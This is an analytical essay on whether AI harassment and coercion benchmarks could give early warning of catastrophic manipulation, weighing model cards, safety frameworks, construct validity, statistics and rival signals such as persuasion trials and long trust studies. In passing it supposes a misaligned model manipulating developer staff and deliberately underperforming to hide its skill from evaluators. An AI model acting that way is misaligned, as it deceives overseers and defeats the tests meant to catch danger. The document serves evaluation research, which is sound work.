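A simulated target might still predict whether a tactic would change someone's mind if researchers first checked it against real people. They could give it the opening view of each participant in a human trial, have it read the same conversation, and see whether its view changed when the participant's did. This check is hardly possible for threats, because no ethical trial could supply the human results.

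### Published results for current models

Some developers now report on manipulation when they release a model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dual-use capabilities, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google describes its methods in more detail and says it relies mainly on trials with people to judge whether a model is near its critical level for manipulation.

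Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help someone decide. In a trial with 610 people in the United Kingdom, both models changed views and behaviour more than cards did on most measures. But the two models' effects did not differ significantly, and neither model came close to the threshold at which Google would investigate further.

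This comparison is especially useful for judging whether tactics can give early warning because it involves two models, not just two sets of instructions for one. The newer model used more manipulative tactics, and FAR.AI likewise found that Gemini had become more willing to argue for extreme causes. Yet Google could not detect any increase in the newer model's influence over people. A developer who relied on the count of tactics would have raised an alarm that the human trial did not support.

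But the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement. Only 421 of the 610 participants were in the group that talked to a model, so a real difference of several percentage points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro might not have been statistically significant. Two generations of one company's model are also too few to establish a trend.

Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. FAR.AI's results look much worse, but FAR.AI counted attempts to persuade. A calm, sympathetic argument for a terrible cause is such an attempt, though a classifier may not flag it as overtly harmful.

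Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a much longer section on manipulation, which includes testing by independent experts. The report's section on safeguards against misuse describes tests involving cyberattacks and weapons, but has no separate heading for manipulation.

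## The argument for harassment as an early warning, premise by premise

Developers test models for manipulation before release to learn of a danger before it does harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers start even earlier, before training a more powerful model, by studying weaker ones that "might provide early warning signs", such as their previous models or small experimental versions of the planned one. They would test these for dangerous abilities and try to forecast how the new model would score. The paper lists nine kinds of dangerous ability. Its entry on persuasion and manipulation includes getting people to do things they would not otherwise do, even unethical things, but harassment and threats are not on the list.

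Companies soon built the idea into their safety frameworks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reported that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks explicitly discussed a safety buffer, a margin between the ability that triggers a warning and the ability that does serious harm. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) suggested breaking each dangerous capability into precursors, which companies would report as "early warning shots" to government AI safety institutes before releasing a model. Google now sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model could reach a critical level before its next assessment.

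In these schemes, the warning comes from a weaker or partial form of the ability that developers fear. Harassment is a different behaviour, so anyone who treats it as a warning has to show how it is connected to dangerous manipulation. The argument needs five premises:

1. Coercive messaging and catastrophic manipulation draw on the same abilities.
2. The ability to coerce appears first, and early enough for someone to respond.
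3. Researchers can measure it ethically, through experiments or records of real incidents.
4. The measurement reveals something that a model's general capability does not.
5. Someone would act on the warning.

### Whether coercion and manipulation need the same abilities

Catastrophic manipulation calls for six abilities, and today's abusive and deceptive messages require some of them. The table is a rough judgement of how much skill each kind of message demands from a model:

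| Ability | Building trust in a scam | Threat with real leverage | Bluffed threat | Harassment | Intimidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustaining trust over weeks | Much | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Moving suspicious targets | Some | Little | Much | Little | Little |
| Hiding a goal | Much | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Obtaining one costly act | Much | Little | Much | Little | Some |
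| Adapting to resistance | Much | Some | Much | Little | Some |
| Coordinating many conversations | Much | Little | Little | Some | Some |

Gaining a victim's trust, as scammers do, has the most in common with catastrophic manipulation. The main difference is that a scam victim usually has no particular reason to be suspicious, while a developer's staff do. A bluffing blackmailer does face a suspicious target, because his victim already knows he is hostile.

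Comparing tasks in this way can mislead, however, because one underlying trait can produce very different behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses a personality scale based on patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors and students who later dropped out of high school also scored high. No simple description of behaviour covers all three groups, but clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed each result. Writing a good threat and winning an employee's trust might likewise both depend on how well a model predicts people's reactions.

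Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl argued that researchers must investigate it whenever they have no fully adequate standard to check the test against. A harassment score has no such standard, because nobody can compare it with catastrophes that have not happened. Researchers can still build what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a set of laws linking the trait to things anyone can observe, and test its predictions. People first accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, but they came to trust it more than touch because its readings fitted other regularities, such as the steady melting points of materials.

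If threats and trust-building depend on the same skill, models that write more convincing bluffs should also earn more trust over a week of conversation. The effect of training can also be checked. Cronbach and Meehl noted that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Similarly, if a developer can lower a model's harassment score by training it to refuse, while the model remains just as good at winning trust, the score is a poor measure of manipulative skill.

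None of the experiments on threats or trust has tested these predictions directly, and research on benchmarks gives little reason to assume they would hold. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks claiming to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The researchers note that this may be because such concepts have many sides, rather than because the benchmarks are badly designed. Either way, a shared label such as "manipulation" is weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing.

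Even a strong correlation between harassment and manipulation scores would not show that one warns of the other. In one of Desai and colleagues' analyses, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A harassment benchmark and a manipulation benchmark might therefore agree mainly because both use a language model as judge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scores evidence on whether researchers have ruled out other explanations, including that a model was merely following instructions. A benchmark in which the model is instructed to harass someone can hardly rule that out. Benchmarks on other topics also have validity problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 53 percent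 offered any evidence of construct validity.

The first premise is therefore plausible for scams that depend on trust, partly plausible for bluffs and implausible for harassment.

### Whether the warning would come in time

A model would have to learn to bluff well before it could manipulate a suspicious employee if manipulation took every skill that a good bluff takes and several more, but the two tasks overlap only partly. A model could become a trusted research assistant without ever learning to frighten anyone, and so become dangerous while its threats were still clumsy.

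Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers in general have no good grounds for relying on precursors. The gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the time between tests, or the ability may appear without the expected precursor. A single cause, such as better software around a model, may also produce both at once. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaws. With a new set of tools, the same model exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A comparable advance in memory or planning could improve a model's extortion and its long-term manipulation in the same week.

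How much notice a developer needs depends on how often it tests and how long it takes to respond. Suppose it tests every six months and needs four months to put new safeguards in place. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test, so the precursor has to appear at least ten months before the danger. Google says it may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if rapid progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. That helps if the precursor appears only shortly before the danger, but not if it never appears.

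Harassment has the opposite problem, because it appeared too early to be a useful warning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, already produced abuse in most baseline conversations in Padhi and colleagues' benchmark. Because this warning began years ago and never stopped, it cannot show that the danger has moved closer. Shevlane and colleagues recommend tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can follow a model's progress towards a dangerous level. For coercion, an easy test might be whether a model produces an insult. A hard test, the only kind that would be informative now, might be whether its bluff still works on a sceptical adult who asks for proof.

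Real crimes are likely to give a later warning than tests do. Criminals adopt a model once it is profitable, which can be later than when it becomes able to do the job. Insiders at scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper. A developer's staff may also use a new model for months before any criminal can. Barnett and Thiergart point out that training a powerful misaligned model and using it internally could be enough to lose control of it. Crimes committed with older models could still warn of the risk from the next model, but only if manipulative ability grows fairly steadily from one model to the next.

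### Whether anyone can measure coercion ethically

Researchers would have to threaten people to find out whether a model's threats make more people pay. Asking for informed consent would spoil the experiment, because volunteers who know that nobody will publish anything have little to fear. Without consent, the researchers would be treating their subjects as a blackmailer treats his victims, and apologizing afterwards would not undo weeks of fear.

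Such a trial would also need many victims. Suppose that 10 percent of people pay after receiving a form letter and 12 percent pay after receiving one written by a model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would have to threaten about 7,700 people, which no benefit to science could justify.

Even milder tests carry risks. Shevlane and colleagues warn that evaluations can distress the people hired to take part, and that methods for drawing out a dangerous ability can help attackers. If researchers published a collection of threats that had worked on real people, extortionists could copy them.

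Researchers can measure related skills without frightening anyone. In Make-me-say, a game that Google DeepMind developed, a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word while hiding its goal. The person loses nothing if the model succeeds. Researchers could gather evidence about real coercion by using decoys who pose as victims, and by tracing payments to different versions of an extortionist's letter. But a harmless game is a proxy for coercion, which is a proxy for catastrophic manipulation, and researchers need separate evidence that each proxy is valid.

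Records of real incidents avoid the ethical problem because the harm has already happened. Their weakness is that the number of recorded cases depends on more than the number of crimes:

recorded AI-written cases = actual AI-written cases × share reported × share of those recognised as AI-written

Suppose criminals sextort 1,000 people with AI-written messages in each of two years. In the first year, victims report 10 percent of the cases and investigators recognise 20 percent of the reported ones as AI-written, so the official count is 20. In the second year, a publicity campaign raises reporting to 15 percent, and investigators start checking for AI and recognise 40 percent of the reported cases as AI-written. The count triples to 60, although the crime has not changed.

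Reporting habits can also hide an increase. Sextortion works by making victims afraid of exposure, and the same fear keeps them from going to the police. If threats became more effective, more victims might pay and stay silent, and reports could fall. Successful manipulation is even harder to count because the victim may never realise it happened. If a growing share of reports described clumsy failures, models might be getting worse at manipulation, or their successes might be going unnoticed.

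Detection by companies also distorts the figures. A developer can investigate only what happens on its own service, and it finds more misuse when it employs more investigators. If it publishes everything it finds, it may seem more dangerous than a competitor that investigates little.

These distortions matter because Google considers how often and how severely people have misused similar models when it decides what safeguards a model needs. A low number of recorded incidents can justify weaker safeguards, even if the number is low because nobody noticed the others.

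Better methods would remove some of the bias. Each year, researchers could ask the same questions of a random sample of the public, including people who never went to the police. They could also check a random sample of reports for signs of AI, using the same procedure each time. Both methods would show trends more reliably than a total does, although victims might still be reluctant to answer, and text rarely shows for certain who or what wrote it.

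### Whether it adds anything to general capability

Even an accurate measure of harassment could be redundant. Models improve at many things together, and developers already measure their general capability. Let M stand for a model being capable of dangerous manipulation, H for its result on the harassment measure and G for its general capability. The measure is informative only if

P(M | H, G) ≠ P(M | G)

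In words, among models that are equally capable in general, the harassment result must change the probability that a model is dangerous.

A measure can fail this test and still appear to predict danger. Suppose there are 1,000 weak models, of which 20 are dangerous, and 1,000 strong models, of which 200 are. The harassment alarm goes off for 10 percent of weak models and 80 percent of strong ones, whether or not they are dangerous. Overall, 18 percent of the models that set it off are dangerous, compared with about 5 percent of the others. But a strong model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and a weak one a 2 percent chance, whether or not the alarm goes off, so the alarm adds nothing for someone who already knows which kind of model it is.

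Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with abilities such as reasoning and knowledge than with other benchmarks of the same safety concept. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that researchers should measure how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with general capability and prefer benchmarks designed to control for it. Otherwise, developers can appear to make progress on safety just by building more capable models.

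Tests of refusal were an exception in Desai and colleagues' data because they measured something distinct from capability. A harassment benchmark that mainly records whether a model refuses may therefore pass the first half of the test, since it may provide information that G does not. But that information is about how the developer trained the model to respond to requests, which has little bearing on M. A measure of how well a model threatens people would be more relevant to M, but it is more likely to correlate with G. Shevlane and colleagues expect results on dangerous capabilities to often correlate with overall capability. If the correlation were 0.8, the two measures would share 64 percent of their variation (0.8 squared), leaving at most 36 percent for anything specific to threats.

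In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed substantially in how far they moved people's opinions. Skill at influencing people can apparently vary among models of similar size, so measuring it directly could well give developers information about manipulation that measures of general capability miss. There is much less reason to expect a harassment score to do the same.

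Safeguards create a further difficulty, which medical researchers know from surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome that patients care about, as blood pressure may stand in for heart disease. It lets researchers finish a trial sooner or with fewer patients. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for using one. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received must not change the expected rate of the true outcome. With S for the surrogate, T for the true outcome and x for the treatment, a simplified version is

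P(T | S, x) = P(T | S)

The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome, since otherwise it would be useless.

The condition fails if a treatment affects patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* gives the two CAST trials of 1989 and 1992 as the classic example. Doctors had expected the drugs to save lives because they suppressed abnormal heart rhythms, but the drugs increased deaths. Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may work well for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

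For a language model, the treatment is whatever the developer has done to it, including refusal training, which acts directly on the harassment score and may not affect manipulative skill at all. Suppose an older model complies with 40 percent of requests for a threat, and 30 percent of its threats would convince a victim. It then produces a convincing threat for 12 percent of requests. Its successor complies with only 2 percent of requests, but 90 percent of its threats would be convincing, so it produces a convincing threat for 1.8 percent. The score is 85 percent lower, but the successor is three times as skilled. Anyone who stole the successor and removed its refusal training would have a far more dangerous tool than the older model, and the successor would also have this greater skill if it were misaligned and pursuing its own goal.

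Developers can partly separate a model's skill from its willingness to use it by testing a version without refusal training. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, because the finished model may reveal little about what the underlying model can do. A misaligned model could still hide its skill by deliberately performing badly.

### What a warning or its absence would mean

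Suppose that a signal passed all these tests reasonably well. How much it should change anyone's mind would still depend on how common dangerous models are and how often the signal gives a false alarm. Imagine that 5 percent of models are dangerous, and that the signal fires for 90 percent of those and 40 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Signal fires | Signal stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
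| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not dangerous | 380 | 570 | 950 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

If the signal fires, the chance that the model is dangerous is 45 in 425, or about 11 percent. If it does not fire, the chance is 5 in 575, or just under 1 percent. Although the signal catches nine out of ten dangerous models, it gives about eight false alarms for each correct one because harmless models are so much more common. If it fired for only 5 percent of harmless models, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous would rise to 49 percent.

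In this example, the absence of the warning signal is more informative than its presence. But this assumes the signal catches 90 percent of dangerous models, and nobody knows the real figure. If it caught only half of them, a model without the signal would still have a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, hardly less than the original 5 percent. If safeguards or deliberate underperformance suppressed the signal in 70 percent of dangerous models, that chance would be nearly 6 percent, slightly higher than the original estimate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. A low harassment score would be especially weak evidence of safety because developers have trained many models to score low.

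An 11 percent chance can still justify a response if the response costs little compared with the harm. A precaution that would prevent the harm completely is worth taking if its cost, as a share of the harm, is lower than the probability of danger. The signal therefore changes the decision only for precautions that cost between about 1 and 11 percent of the harm. Below that range, a precaution is worth taking with or without the signal, and above it, none is. A developer might reasonably respond to the signal with further tests or tighter internal access without cancelling the model.

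### Whether anyone would act

Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a developer who gets a worrying result could investigate the cause, change its training methods, train a smaller model or delay training. Google partly commits itself to a response. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. If Google concludes that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

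A warning threshold based on early guesses may prove far too low, and staff will stop taking it seriously if harmless models keep crossing it, so there is a fair case for allowing it to be raised. A sceptic will see this as permission to silence any inconvenient alarm. The danger lies in letting the company that wants to release the model decide. Requiring an outside reviewer to approve any change would reduce that risk.

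Vague thresholds make inaction even easier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had set a fairly precise numerical threshold for rapid AI research but had not explained how it would measure this, and had given no numbers for its other thresholds. Google has no tracked level for manipulation below the critical one, so a result below that level would have no obvious consequence beyond the alert threshold.

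The people who see an increase in coercion may also be unable to do anything about catastrophic manipulation. Police, child protection charities and social media companies hold most of the evidence on sextortion, while developers decide how much access a new model gets. Pistillo and Stix propose reporting precursors to dangerous capabilities, including persuasion and manipulation, before a model's release. This would help with results from a developer's own tests, but it would not bring police evidence to developers, so someone would need to arrange that separately.

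Harassment hurts people now, so governments and companies have good reason to respond to it even if it predicts nothing. But the usual responses would not prepare developers for a model that manipulates their staff, and refusal training would also lower the harassment score and so remove the warning. Shevlane and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommend that changes to training address the underlying cause rather than just improve a model's score, and that testers keep some evaluations private so that developers cannot train on them.

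### Rival signals

Developers have other ways to look for early signs of dangerous manipulation:

| Signal | What it can reveal | When results arrive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment benchmark | Willingness to write abuse | Before release | Mostly reflects refusal training |
| Persuasion trial | Changes in real people's opinions | Before release | Short conversations and low stakes |
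| Phishing test | Whether people take a specific action | Before release | A click costs almost nothing |
| Long trust study | Trust, a hidden goal and adaptation | Before release, but slowly | Small groups and harmless requests |
| Incident monitoring | Costly acts under real pressure | Usually after release | Distorted counts |

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that testers specify a harmful outcome and a particular actor, then measure how much closer the model brings that actor to the outcome than existing tools do. Even an excellent model may not help a propagandist much if he still lacks an audience. By this standard, a harassment benchmark is a poor choice, because being able to generate insults doesn't bring anyone closer to staging a coup or stealing a model's weights.

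Persuasion trials are better because they measure real effects and can compare a new model with an old one. Akbulut and colleagues found that tactics did not reliably predict success, which is a strong reason to measure outcomes directly. But persuasion trials show little about whether a model could get one wary person to make a sacrifice.

An organisation can repeat phishing tests every few months under the same conditions. But a higher click rate may only mean that a model has become better at finding facts about people, and a single email doesn't test whether the model can build trust or adapt to its target.

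Long trust studies come closest to what the threat models describe, although Gressel and colleagues' experiment used unsuspecting people and ended with a trivial request. Researchers could run a more demanding version without being cruel. They could warn participants that their partner might try to deceive them, and give each one a code worth $50 as long as they kept it secret. The model would then try to persuade them to reveal it. Participants would knowingly accept a small risk, and the study would test whether the model could get people with reason to be suspicious to give up money.

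Such a study need not be very expensive. If an older model obtained the code from 20 percent of participants and a newer one from 30 percent, about 290 people per model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 15 minutes a day for a week and $15 an hour, paying all 580 for their time would cost about $15,000, plus up to $29,000 for the codes. A month-long version would cost more and test trust better, but it might delay a release, so developers would be tempted to skip it.

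Incident monitoring cannot replace these experiments, because its results come late and are hard to interpret. But it can improve them by showing which approaches criminals find worth using. If sextortionists began to rely on models to talk victims out of their doubts, testers would know to test for that skill in the next model.

A harassment measure might still be worth adding to a better signal. Suppose a trust study flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of the rest. If 5 percent of models are dangerous, a flagged model would have a 32 percent chance of being dangerous. If the harassment signal from the earlier example also flagged it, the chance would rise to about 52 percent. This assumes the two signals give false alarms independently. If both mainly follow general capability, they will tend to be wrong about the same models, and the harassment signal will add much less.
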